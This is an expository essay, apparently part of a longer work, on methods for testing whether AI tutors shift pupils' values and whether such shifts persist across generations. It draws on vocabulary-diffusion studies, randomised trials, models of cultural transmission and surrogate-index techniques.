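A test much like the matching test has already worked for vocabulary. In *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024) studied 14 million biomedical abstracts. They extended each word's trend from 2021 and 2022 to estimate how common it would have been in 2024 without ChatGPT. "Delves" was 28 times as common as expected. The words that rose during the pandemic were mostly content words, such as "respiratory", but those that rose in 2024 were almost all style words. The researchers concluded that AI had processed at least 10 per cent of that year's abstracts.

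The estimate has risen since. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, used a different method on full papers and found signs of AI assistance in 89 per cent of those from December 2025. They warn that the comparison with an imagined world without ChatGPT becomes less reliable each year, because people may start to copy the words chatbots use often or deliberately avoid them. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) cites an objection that changes in vocabulary are not a calibrated measure of how common AI use is.

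A word in a paper may also come straight from the chatbot without becoming part of the author's own vocabulary. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) therefore studied unscripted speech in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*. The current version covers 824,634 podcast episodes up to April 2026. The researchers measured how strongly ChatGPT's models favoured each of 3,535 words when editing human texts, then checked whether speakers used the favoured words more after ChatGPT's release. To estimate how use of those words would have changed without ChatGPT, they used words that the models neither favoured nor avoided.

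Twenty-eight of the 36 words ChatGPT most favours became more common in science and technology podcasts after its release. Yakura and colleagues found no such rise when they repeated the analysis with false, earlier release dates. A study of values could run a similar check by applying its predictions to changes between two cohorts that finished school before AI tutors existed. If the predictions fit those changes equally well, the tutor is a poor explanation for later changes.

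The team also ran an experiment with 496 people, who played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, people described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. Only 15 people noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary. This is good evidence that people pick up a chatbot's habits without meaning to, but adopting a word doesn't require them to give up something they care about.

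Words are easier to trace than values. Papers and podcasts provide monthly records from years before ChatGPT, whereas values surveys are usually years apart. There are thousands of words to compare but only ten values in Schwartz's circle, and a rise in one value tends to come with a fall in its opposite. Few things besides AI would make people suddenly say "delve", but many could make them more independent-minded. A model's vocabulary is also easier to measure than its values. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) counts how often each word appears in model-written and human-written continuations of texts. A similar comparison of a tutor's values with those of human teachers requires someone to judge which values each comment favours.

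Even a chatbot's influence on word choice is becoming harder to trace. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44 per cent more common than expected 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release, but later fell below the expected level. Yakura and colleagues suggest that people began to avoid the word once they recognised it as a sign of AI, and that newer models also use it less. Influence was also easier to trace during the roughly 18 months when most chatbot users were using the same model. Pupils may start to avoid opinions that sound like a chatbot's, too. A matching test would then miss the tutor's earlier influence, or even make it look as if the tutor had pushed them the other way.

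### Why heavy users prove little

Pupils who use the tutor a lot may have had different values before they started. Leena may write to the tutor every evening because she already likes to question rules.

The Belgian trial shows how large this bias can be. When Polanco-Jiménez and De Witte compared only pupils who finished, the tailored chatbot appeared to raise what they remembered two months later by nearly 0.4 SD, but estimates based on the original lottery were close to zero. If self-selection can create an apparent effect that large on a tax test, it could easily create one of 0.1 SD on values.

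Harrison and colleagues found a similar pattern in their trial of Medly, an AI tutor for science. Pupils who answered more of Medly's questions did better in the final test, and the estimated benefit grew when the researchers looked only at pupils who had answered at least 10, 20 or 30. They don't call this a causal effect, because keener or abler pupils may answer more questions. They suggest assigning the amount of practice at random. Leena's school could randomly assign some pupils one session a week and others three.

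Repeated surveys help when such a lottery is impossible. Suppose heavy users score 0.30 SD higher on independence than light users in June. If they already scored 0.25 SD higher the previous September, before anyone had the tutor, at most 0.05 SD of the gap developed during the year. An earlier survey might show that the gap was already growing by 0.05 SD a year, in which case we would expect the same increase without the tutor.

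Logs can show whether a pupil started using the tutor before or after her values changed. If her independence rises between September and January but she starts using the tutor only in February, the tutor can't have caused that rise. If use comes first, the tutor is a more plausible cause, though a quarrel with her parents might have led her to the tutor and also changed her priorities. Logs can also show how pupils use the tutor. Chung and colleagues stored every message and code edit with its time, and used a language model to distinguish pupils who asked for explanations from those who just wanted the answer. A similar analysis could identify pupils who discuss moral questions, but those pupils also choose their topics.

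### Four ways a tutor could change values

Even if a lottery shows that having the tutor changed Leena's values, what it said may not be the reason. The tutor also takes up her time, affects how much she learns and gets her used to consulting a machine.

If the tutor's content matters, pupils' values should shift in the direction their version leans. The strongest evidence would be a reversal, in which a tutor that stressed obligations made otherwise similar pupils more dutiful. The effect should also be largest on topics the tutor discussed.

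Time with the tutor may replace time with teachers and classmates. In that case, a balanced tutor should have much the same effect as a leaning one, and so should silent practice software that takes equally long. The effect should shrink if pupils keep their class discussions. Researchers could test content and lost time together by assigning pupils at random to four groups. The changes in independence might look like this, measured against the group with a balanced tutor and a teacher:

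| | Teacher comments too | Tutor replaces the teacher's comments |
|---|---:|---:|
| Balanced tutor | 0 | 0.04 SD |
| Tutor that favours independence | 0.06 SD | 0.10 SD |

Here the tutor's lean adds 0.06 SD whether or not the teacher comments, and losing the teacher's comments adds 0.04 SD with either tutor. If the figure in the bottom right were 0.16 SD, the lean would have more influence when no teacher challenged it.

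How well pupils learn could also change their values, as it may have done among the Kenyan girls whose scholarships kept them in school. This explanation would be more likely if the same change appeared among pupils who learned equally well from human teachers. The Taipei trial nearly offers another test, because both groups had the same chatbot but one learned more. If the two groups' values had differed at the end, the general lean of the chatbot's comments would have been an unlikely cause, though the extra practice time could still have been one.

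A tutor can also affect pupils' confidence. Polanco-Jiménez and De Witte report that the tailored chatbot raised self-confidence and the generic one lowered it, although both taught the same subject. Much of that evidence comes from the minority who finished. If the effect is real, a tutor that never mentions independence might still encourage it by helping pupils feel capable.

Pupils who had learned to defer to an AI tutor would accept its answers even on questions unrelated to its usual lean. Researchers could test for this by giving pupils the same bad advice, labelled as coming from either a teacher or an AI system. If tutored pupils followed the AI-labelled advice more often than untutored pupils did, but followed the teacher-labelled advice no more often, that would suggest they had learned to defer to AI. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) uses such labels in a study of 27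 programming students, who chatted with tutors presented as human and as AI. That is too few people to detect small effects, but the method would work in a larger trial. It could also identify pupils whom a values questionnaire would miss because they say they make up their own minds but rely on the tutor to tell them what to think.

Statistics alone can't reliably divide an effect among these mechanisms. In the Taipei trial, a mediation analysis attributed almost all of the gain to time and effort. The lottery had assigned the order of problems, but pupils decided how hard to work, so Chung and colleagues say this result isn't necessarily causal. Where possible, researchers should assign the mechanism itself at random, as in the four-group design.

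### When the tutor changes during the study

Researchers making any of these comparisons need to specify which tutor they mean. Harrison and colleagues distinguish evaluation lag, the time between a technology's arrival and credible evidence about it, from intervention drift, the change in the technology during that time. Suppliers change the model, the interface or the feedback, and schools change how they use it. A three-year study of values may therefore produce a sound estimate for a tutor that no longer exists.

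They propose running short randomised trials and repeating them as the product changes. In the four-week Medly trial, pupils offered the tutor scored 0.33 SD higher than those who revised in other ways. The result is preliminary, since nearly a third of the pupils missed the final test and Medly paid for the evaluation. The approach suits test scores better than values, which may take years to change. But short trials could show whether each new version affects narrower attitudes, while a longer study follows the same pupils' values.

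Harrison and colleagues point out that not every update creates a new intervention. A tutor's purpose and teaching methods may stay the same when the underlying model changes. But its value profile might change, and nobody would notice if the tutor was still described as helping pupils reason for themselves. Researchers therefore need to repeat the earlier test with pupils' drafts on every version.

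They can then calculate how much lean each pupil has met. Take the number of comments that appeal to the writer's own judgement, subtract the number that appeal to her obligations, and divide by the total. A version with 140 and 60 such comments scores 0.4, one with 100 of each scores 0, and one with 90 and 110 scores −0.1. Suppose Leena uses these three versions for one school year each, with 35 sessions a year. Her total is

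$$35 \times 0.4 + 35 \times 0 + 35 \times (-0.1) = 10.5.$$

A pupil who starts a year later, and has the last version for two years, gets a total of −7. Both pupils have had 105 sessions with what their school calls the same tutor, but on balance it has pushed them in opposite directions. This sum treats every session as equally influential, which may be wrong, but researchers can use it to make a prediction they couldn't make by counting hours.

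A study must record the exact model and the dates each pupil had access to it, along with the supplier's and school's instructions, the safety filters, any teaching materials the tutor can search, and whether it remembers earlier conversations. It should keep the test drafts and the tutor's comments on them, because the supplier may withdraw the model before researchers think of another test to run on it. It should also record how each school used the tutor. Teachers in only six of the 39 teacher-run trials of Medly returned a survey about how they had used it, and even among those six, two had set it as homework and four had used it in lessons.

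Using the same version of the tutor for the whole study would make the result easier to interpret, if the supplier agreed and could still fix serious faults. But the tutor would become increasingly outdated, and more pupils might turn to a newer chatbot at home. If updates are unavoidable, researchers can give each new version to a randomly chosen half of the pupils a term before the rest, then compare the two groups.

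## When does a change in pupils become a change between generations?

A trial could show that the tutor made Leena's class more independent-minded and still reveal little about her generation. The change would be generational only if it lasted into adulthood, spread across most of her cohort and reached the cohort's children.

### Does a shift at twelve last?

Suppose an AI tutor raises independence among twelve-year-olds by 0.15 SD. Whether any of that increase lasts until they are forty depends on when people's values settle, and researchers disagree about this.

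On one view, what people learn before adulthood mostly stays with them. *Opening "Openness to Change"* quotes David Sears, who described the results of early learning as "relatively immune" to later change. Krosnick and Alwin (1989), in *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change*, tested two other hypotheses. The impressionable-years hypothesis is that people are very open to change in late adolescence and early adulthood, then abruptly become much less so for the rest of their lives. The increasing-persistence hypothesis is that they become gradually more resistant throughout life. A fourth possibility is that people stay open to change at every age.

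To see what each view predicts for Oskar, we can invent some rates at which his shift fades:

| View | Yearly fading | Left at 18 | Left at 26 | Left at 40 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Early learning persists | 1% | 0.14 SD | 0.13 SD | 0.11 SD |
| Impressionable years | 3% before 18, 15% from 18 to 25, then 1% | 0.12 SD | 0.03 SD | 0.03 SD |
| Increasing persistence | 10% at 12, then half a point less each year | 0.09 SD | 0.06 SD | 0.05 SD |
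| Lifelong openness | 10% | 0.08 SD | 0.03 SD | 0.01 SD |

With these rates, a survey at eighteen would barely distinguish the last two views, and one at twenty-six couldn't distinguish impressionable years from lifelong openness, so researchers would need to survey Oskar at several ages. The table's figures also depend on later influences not favouring independence. If he keeps using a similar AI system at university, the shift could grow during his impressionable years instead of disappearing.

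Krosnick and Alwin used panel surveys of American voters conducted between 1956 and 1980. *How are an individual’s political values formed?* (2026) describes their findings as reasonable support for the impressionable years hypothesis, and puts those years at 18 to 25. But young adults might change more simply because more happens to them, as they leave home and start work. *Opening "Openness to Change"* addresses this by studying responses to the Watergate scandal while holding exposure constant, and it also supports the hypothesis.

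This evidence is about adults' political attitudes, so it can't show how firmly a twelve-year-old holds a new value. If the hypothesis applies to values too, a tutor that Leena uses until she leaves school may have a more lasting influence than the same tutor in Oskar's class.

### How fast new cohorts change a society

Now suppose the shift does last. Imagine a country whose adults belong to 60 cohorts of equal size, aged 18 to 77. Each year one cohort reaches adulthood after years of AI tutoring, and the oldest cohort, which never had any, dies. If every exposed cohort is 0.15 SD more independent-minded, the adult average after $t$ years has moved by

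$$0.15 \times \frac{t}{60}.$$

After 20 years, a third of adults belong to exposed cohorts and the adult average has moved by 0.05 SD. It takes 60 years to move the full 0.15 SD. The change is slower in an ageing country, where the young cohorts are smaller.

To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting even a shift of 0.05 SD, researchers would need national random samples of about 6,300 adults at both the start and the end of the 20 years. And as we saw with age, period and cohort, they still wouldn't know what caused the shift.

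The 0.15 SD is an average for the whole cohort, so it depends on how many pupils the tutor influences. In May 2026, 29 per cent of invited pupils used Estonia's app. If a tutor moved only that share of each cohort by 0.15 SD, the cohort's average would move by 0.04 SD, and the adult average would move by less than 0.015 SD after 20 years.

Influence among peers could make up some of the difference. Say the tutor alone would raise a cohort's average by 0.10 SD, but each pupil also moves by a third of the distance her cohort moves. The total shift $x$ then satisfies

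$$x = 0.10 + \frac{x}{3},$$

which gives 0.15 SD. Exposed cohorts might also influence older people, as the Indian gender programme seems to have influenced some pupils' fathers. If they moved all the unexposed adults by 0.03 SD, the adult average after 20 years would have moved by 0.07 SD instead of 0.05.

Later experiences such as jobs, marriages and political crises might reduce the remaining shift by 5% each year after a cohort turns eighteen. The adult average would then have moved by only 0.03 SD after 20 years. Even after 60 years, when every adult had once had an AI tutor, it would have moved by less than 0.05 SD, a third of what a lasting shift would produce. Whether the shift lasts therefore matters at least as much to the long-run average as how large it was at school.

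### From parents to children

Leena's own children may learn values from her, but they will also learn them from other people. Bisin and Verdier (2001), in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences*, model both. In their simplest version, each family has one parent and one child, and there are two possible values. We can call them independence and obedience, depending on which a person puts first. A parent with value $i$ passes it on directly with probability $d_i$. If that fails, the child copies someone chosen at random from society, such as a teacher or a peer. If a share $q_i$ of the population holds value $i$, the child ends up with the parent's value with probability

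$$P_{ii} = d_i + (1-d_i)\,q_i.$$

Parents in the model judge their children's choices by their own preferences, so they all want children who share their values. But passing on values takes effort, and parents in the majority can make less of it because their children are more likely to pick up the same values from other people. In a version given by Bisin and Verdier (2023) in *Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission*, a parent's effort is $d_i = (1-q_i)V_i$, where $q_i$ is the share of the population with the parent's value and $V_i$ is how much the parent minds the child having the other value.

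For example, suppose 80 per cent of adults put independence first and $V$ is 0.5 for everyone. Independence-minded parents pass on their value directly with probability $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$. Obedience-minded parents try harder because they are in the minority, so they pass on theirs directly with probability $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$. In the next generation, the share who put independence first falls to about 75 per cent. If this continues, the two groups end up equal in size.

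An AI tutor is another source of values outside the family, but it doesn't necessarily reflect the surrounding society. The 2023 review describes a similar model by Carvalho, in which schools or mainstream media replace the random role model and transmit one mainstream value.

We can extend the original model in the same way. Suppose a child takes her value from the tutor with probability $m$, whatever her parents think, and otherwise learns as before. The tutor passes on independence with probability $p$. Let $P_{II}$ be the chance that a child of independence-minded parents puts independence first without the tutor, and $P_{OI}$ the same chance for a child of obedience-minded parents. With the tutor, the gap between them becomes

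$$[(1-m)P_{II} + mp] - [(1-m)P_{OI} + mp] = (1-m)(P_{II} - P_{OI}).$$

The tutor's contribution is the same for both kinds of family, so it cancels when they are compared, and the gap between them shrinks. When the two values are about equally common, this gap roughly equals the correlation between parents' and children's values. If a tenth of children take their value from the tutor, a correlation of 0.30 falls to 0.27. If the tutor passes on independence to 80 per cent of those children, the share of all children who put independence first rises from 50 to 53 per cent.

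The same tutor would also shift the next generation's values in the same direction. If parents made no extra effort, each generation would close a tenth of the remaining distance to 80 per cent. Parents who value obedience would probably try harder as their numbers fell, which would slow the change and could strengthen the correlation again.

A tutor can also influence values without lowering the correlation. If it replaces teachers and peers but doesn't change parents' direct influence, the gap stays at 0.30 when both kinds of parents are equally successful, but the share who put independence first still rises to about 52 per cent.

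### How alike are parents and children now?

Most estimates of this resemblance predate AI tutors. *The Intergenerational Transmission of Risk and Trust Attitudes* (Dohmen, Falk and colleagues, 2008) used German survey data from 2003 and 2004 on 3,751 sons and daughters, aged 25 on average, and both their parents. If one parent was one standard deviation (SD) more willing to take risks, the child was about 0.16 SD more willing, or 0.32 SD if both parents were. For trust, the mother's answers mattered more than the father's.

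The resemblance was still clear among children who had moved out, so family members hadn't simply copied one another's answers. When the researchers matched children at random with other parents from their region, the correlations were still positive but much weaker, so the resemblance didn't come only from living in the same area. The prevailing attitude in the region also predicted a child's attitude, even after the researchers accounted for the parents. In the published version (2012), they report that some parental characteristics and family structures strengthen the transmission.

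If independence behaves like willingness to take risks, we can estimate how much of a tutor's effect parents would pass on to their children. If Leena and her future partner were both 0.15 SD more independent-minded as adults, their child would be $0.15 \times 0.32$, or about 0.05 SD, more independent-minded. The effect on their grandchildren would be less than 0.02 SD. These figures may be too high, because Dohmen and colleagues couldn't separate upbringing from genes, and a tutor doesn't change anyone's genes. A lasting difference between generations would therefore depend heavily on children's experiences outside the home, including with their own AI tutors.

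### Why a weaker resemblance isn't enough

If Leena's cohort resembles its parents less than earlier cohorts did, AI is only one possible reason. Social media, friends and new teaching methods can also compete with parents' influence. Any influence from outside the family that doesn't depend on the parents' values would produce the same sign in our model.

Noise can also produce it. Parents answer a questionnaire carefully, say, while teenagers rush through it or interpret its words differently. If the reliability of the teenagers' answers falls from 0.80 to 0.65, a correlation of 0.30 falls to

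$$0.30 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.65}{0.80}} \approx 0.27.$$

That is the same fall we attributed to the tutor, but in this case nobody's values have changed. We could also miss a real change. If AI made every pupil in a cohort more independent-minded by the same amount, the correlation wouldn't change.

A more convincing study would survey parents first, use a lottery to decide which schools get the tutor, and then compare the parent-child correlation in the two groups. If the tutor is responsible, the correlation should fall more where pupils have it, and their values should move in the direction it favours. The correlation is more useful for understanding how an effect works than for finding one, because detecting a change in it requires a very large sample. Detecting a fall from 0.30 to 0.27 would need about 14,700 parent-child pairs in each group, compared with about 4,400 pupils per group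 to detect the rise from 50 to 53 per cent. Both figures ignore the similarity of pupils within schools.

### Predicting adulthood from adolescence

Ministries will decide about AI tutors before Leena turns forty in 2051. Economists face the same delay when they study how childhood programmes affect lifetime earnings. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Surrogate Index* to predict the long-term outcome from several early ones, much as cancer researchers use tumour size to predict survival.

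To apply this to Leena, researchers would start with an older cohort whose values they know at both sixteen and forty. They would use it to estimate how answers at sixteen, together with background characteristics, predict independence at forty. Then they would make the same prediction for each pupil in a trial of the tutor and compare the averages of the tutored and control groups. In symbols, if $S$ is the early outcomes, $X$ the background and $Y$ the value at forty, the index is

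$$\mu(S,X) = E[Y \mid S,X].$$

The simplest version uses only one early outcome. If people in the older cohort who were one SD more independent-minded at sixteen were 0.4 SD more independent-minded at forty, then a tutor effect of 0.15 SD at sixteen would predict an effect of 0.06 SD at forty. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a paper on industry practice, calls a short-run effect used in this way an "autosurrogate".

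In a Californian job-training experiment, Athey and colleagues found that employment data from the first six quarters could replace nine years of data and give a more precise estimate, with standard errors 35 per cent smaller.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind the method. The first is that the early comparison is fair, which a lottery can ensure. The second, called surrogacy, is that once we know a person's early outcomes and background, knowing whether she had the treatment doesn't help us predict the late outcome. The third, called comparability, is that early outcomes predict the late one in the same way for the older cohort as for the people in the trial.

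An AI tutor could easily violate surrogacy. Perhaps the tutor gets Leena used to asking a machine for advice, and at thirty she asks one whether to leave her job. If nobody measured that habit at sixteen, the prediction misses its later effects. The prediction could even have the wrong sign. Pupils might sound more independent at sixteen because the tutor keeps asking what they believe, yet become less independent as adults because they rely on AI to make decisions. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a reversal of this kind, called the surrogate paradox, in which short-term engagement rises but long-term retention falls.

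Hidden causes could also make 0.4 too high an estimate of how much of the tutor's effect lasts. In the older cohort, independent-minded families may have influenced their children at sixteen and gone on influencing them for decades. Part of the 0.4 would then reflect the family's influence, which the tutor doesn't change. If only half of the 0.4 comes from the value itself persisting, the tutor's effect at forty is 0.03 SD rather than 0.06.

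The older cohort is also a doubtful comparison, because its members reached forty largely without AI. The values they held at sixteen may have lasted partly because nothing like a personal AI adviser influenced them later.

The method has a better record where researchers have many similar treatments to learn from. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used 14 days of data from Netflix experiments to predict effects on day 63. The conclusions agreed with the measured results about 95 per cent of the time, but the index identified only 65 to 79 per cent of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on the full data. Researchers studying AI tutoring want to predict 24 years ahead instead of seven weeks, and no pupils of earlier AI tutors have reached forty.

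They can still use the index if they check its predictions as Leena gets older. They could publish a prediction for her values at twenty-one, see how far off it was, and revise the prediction for forty. Earlier trials with long follow-ups, such as the Indian programme, could also show how quickly effects of schooling tend to shrink.

### Following pupils beyond school

In *AI-Integrated Learning Management System for Middle School*, Etchie and Taiwo (2026) propose a longer study. Pupils in grades 6 to 8 would use a learning platform with AI feedback for one to three years. Researchers would then link their records every year through high school and, where possible, into further education. Control pupils would get the same content on a platform without AI help. The study has no results yet, and its main planned outcomes are academic, such as grades, graduation and college enrolment.

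Much of the plan is about keeping the comparison valid. Each pupil must keep the same code across schools, and researchers must record which pupils move away, drop out or have missing records. Etchie and Taiwo expect tests and curricula to change during the study, so they want to keep some measures constant and report which years they can compare. If schools refuse a lottery, they would introduce the platform in waves until every school has it, which would leave no control group by the time the pupils are adults.

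Values are harder to follow than grades because schools don't record them. Researchers have to find Oskar at eighteen, twenty-six and forty and persuade him to answer the same questions each time. If 90 per cent of the remaining participants answered each year and nobody who left came back, only 23 per cent would remain after 14 years. If 95 per cent answered each year, almost half would remain. Those who stay may be unusually dutiful, which is a serious problem when obedience is one of the values under study. Running fewer surveys and working harder to find people for each one would probably work better than surveying every year.

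The difference in AI exposure between the two groups will also shrink as the control pupils grow up and use AI, so researchers need to keep recording both groups' AI use after the pupils leave school. Without those records, it would be even harder to tell whether the tutor's effect had faded by age twenty-six or the control group had caught up.

Researchers who want to study the next generation should start by surveying the parents of today's pupils. If Leena has a child at thirty, that child will be fifteen in 2056. Researchers could then compare three generations of her family at the same age only if they had surveyed her parents at fifteen, which few studies have done. But they can survey her parents now, before she and her parents influence each other's answers any further, and ask permission to contact the family again.
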